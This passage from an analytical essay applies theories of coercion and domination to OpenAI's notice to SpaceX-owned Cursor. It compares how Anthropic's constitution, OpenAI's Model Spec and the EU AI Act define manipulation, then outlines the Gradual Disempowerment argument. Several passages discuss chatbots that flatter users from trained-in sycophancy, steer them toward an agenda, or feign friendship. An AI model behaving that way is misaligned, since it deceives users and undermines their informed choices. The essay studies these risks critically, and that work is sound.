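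OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, but said it would supply no new models during the notice period.

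Developers would have kept some access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists three options: paying OpenAI directly and connecting their own account to Cursor, installing OpenAI's coding extension, or using another company's models. A personal OpenAI account would not have worked with Cursor's autocomplete or background agents. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) reports that Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, said OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of user traffic.

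OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November it extended that access, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that it set no new deadline. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026) reports that the program now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including the advanced Astra model. The agreement also strengthens the protections on how people may use the models and their outputs. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) notes that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

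Developers lost little compared with what they had in early August, because existing models stayed available throughout. But OpenAI's refusal to supply new models took effect at once, so anyone who relied on Cursor's own contract had to wait for them. Some developers may also have spent time preparing for a cutoff that didn't come. OpenAI acknowledged that its decision affected developers most, but it wasn't trying to get them to do anything. It therefore constrained them without coercing them, much as Anna does when she buys the last loaf.

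It is harder to say whether OpenAI coerced SpaceX. In its notice, OpenAI announced a decision and didn't name anything SpaceX could do to reverse it, so on its face the notice fails the first of Nozick's conditions, that there be a threat. But the two companies then negotiated, and OpenAI got stronger protections. If it gave notice partly to get those terms, it was making a threat compared with the usual course of events, in which it supplied the models, but an offer compared with what the contract entitled SpaceX to expect, since OpenAI had the right to cancel. Clubic points out that OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind, so outsiders can't tell which description fits its motives.

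Even if it was a threat, it probably didn't put SpaceX under enough pressure to count as coercion on Zimmerman's or Anderson's account. A company that can spend $60 billion on a program can survive without models that serve a twentieth of its traffic. Hale would say the two companies coerced each other, but he would say the same of any contract between them.

Domination describes the developers' position better. Truell said his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure" for its business. The developers depended on a contract they hadn't signed and on relations between two companies they didn't control. The notice period and the competing models put some checks on OpenAI's power over them. But the new agreement restored their access without giving them any say in whether they keep it.

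### Where the rules draw the line

Three current sets of rules try to separate acceptable influence from manipulation, using different tests. The test in Anthropic's constitution is how the influence works. Claude may change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, but not by means that "bypass their rational agency". This resembles Hausman and Welch's complaint about nudges. The test is easy to apply to a lie but harder to apply to 37 accurate claims made in a quarter of an hour, because each claim is legitimate evidence but nobody could check them all before answering.

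The Model Spec, OpenAI's equivalent document, focuses on whose purpose the influence serves. It prohibits the assistant from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", directly or indirectly. Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, selectively emphasising some viewpoints, and refusing to engage with controversial topics. The last example is useful because it shows that an assistant can push people by what it leaves out. But an assistant might flatter a user just because its training rewarded flattery, with no identifiable agenda. Sharma and colleagues' worst cases look more like this than like a plan, so the Spec needs its separate rule against sycophancy to cover them.

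Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is narrower. It bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", if several further conditions hold:

1. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
2. It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
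3. They make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The third condition requires a baseline, and the fourth excludes many cases. Kran and colleagues cite the ban as a reason to worry about dark patterns, but their summary doesn't mention the harm requirement. A chatbot that praises its maker's products or pretends to be Ben's friend may distort his decisions, but this article makes that illegal only if significant harm is at least reasonably likely. The ban would almost certainly not cover a false story that gets people to give 20 pence to a real charity, but it might cover one that leads a frightened man to give up his home, if the technique was purposefully manipulative or deceptive.

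It makes sense for a law to be narrower than a company's own standards. Breaking this article can bring a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so regulators need to be able to prove a breach. A company can set a stricter standard for its model, but it can also change that standard whenever it likes.

None of these passages requires coercion. Manipulation can wrong someone who has faced no threat and lost no option, so a rule limited to threats would not cover most of what chatbots can do to people. The passages also do not protect a user whose provider withdraws a product. In the Cursor case, that protection came from an ordinary contract between two companies.

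### Losing influence with nobody coercing anyone

These rules all concern what a particular system does to particular people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose most of their influence over society even if no system ever manipulated or threatened anybody. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part.
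2. As AI systems become better and cheaper at these tasks, competition will lead organisations to use them in place of people.
3. Organisations that depend less on people have less reason to serve them, and people have fewer ways to correct them.
4. So people could gradually lose the ability to keep society in line with what they value, without anybody intending it.

Hale's view that workers are paid because they could harm their employer by leaving helps to explain the third step. If a machine can do a miner's job for less, his leaving would no longer harm the mining company. Nobody has coerced him, but he has lost what Hale would call his power to coerce the company. A government that gets its revenue from a few AI companies might likewise have less to fear from a general strike.

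Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest that before AI systems replace people outright, there will be a stage when people who work with AI assistants compete with people who don't. If the assisted workers write faster but increasingly send out views that aren't really theirs, and still win the work, the values expressed in the economy and in culture could drift away from what people care about. The study of Claude doesn't show that this is happening, because it looked at single conversations, while the argument is about whole institutions over many years.

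One objection is that people don't have to be useful to have influence. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies treat them with great care because they vote and own property. If AI systems do what their owners and users want, people who no longer work could still vote, hold shares and use their AI assistants to dispute tax decisions. They might even know more about what their government is doing than they do now.

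This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the loss is inevitable, but a weaker reason not to worry. A pensioner's vote and property depend on courts, officials and police, which at present all depend on people who could refuse to cooperate. It also helps mainly those who own something. And an assistant that serves each user faithfully doesn't remove competitive pressure. A company director who wants to keep her human staff may still have to replace them if her rivals do, just as Hussain's oil executive has to drill.

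"Without anybody coercing them" may also describe only the start of the process. Suppose the miner has lost his job and spent his savings, and every house and field belongs to someone who doesn't need him. Like Dora, he now has nothing but his clothes and no place to stand without permission. No one had to threaten him to bring this about, but if he sits down in a field, the owner can call the police.
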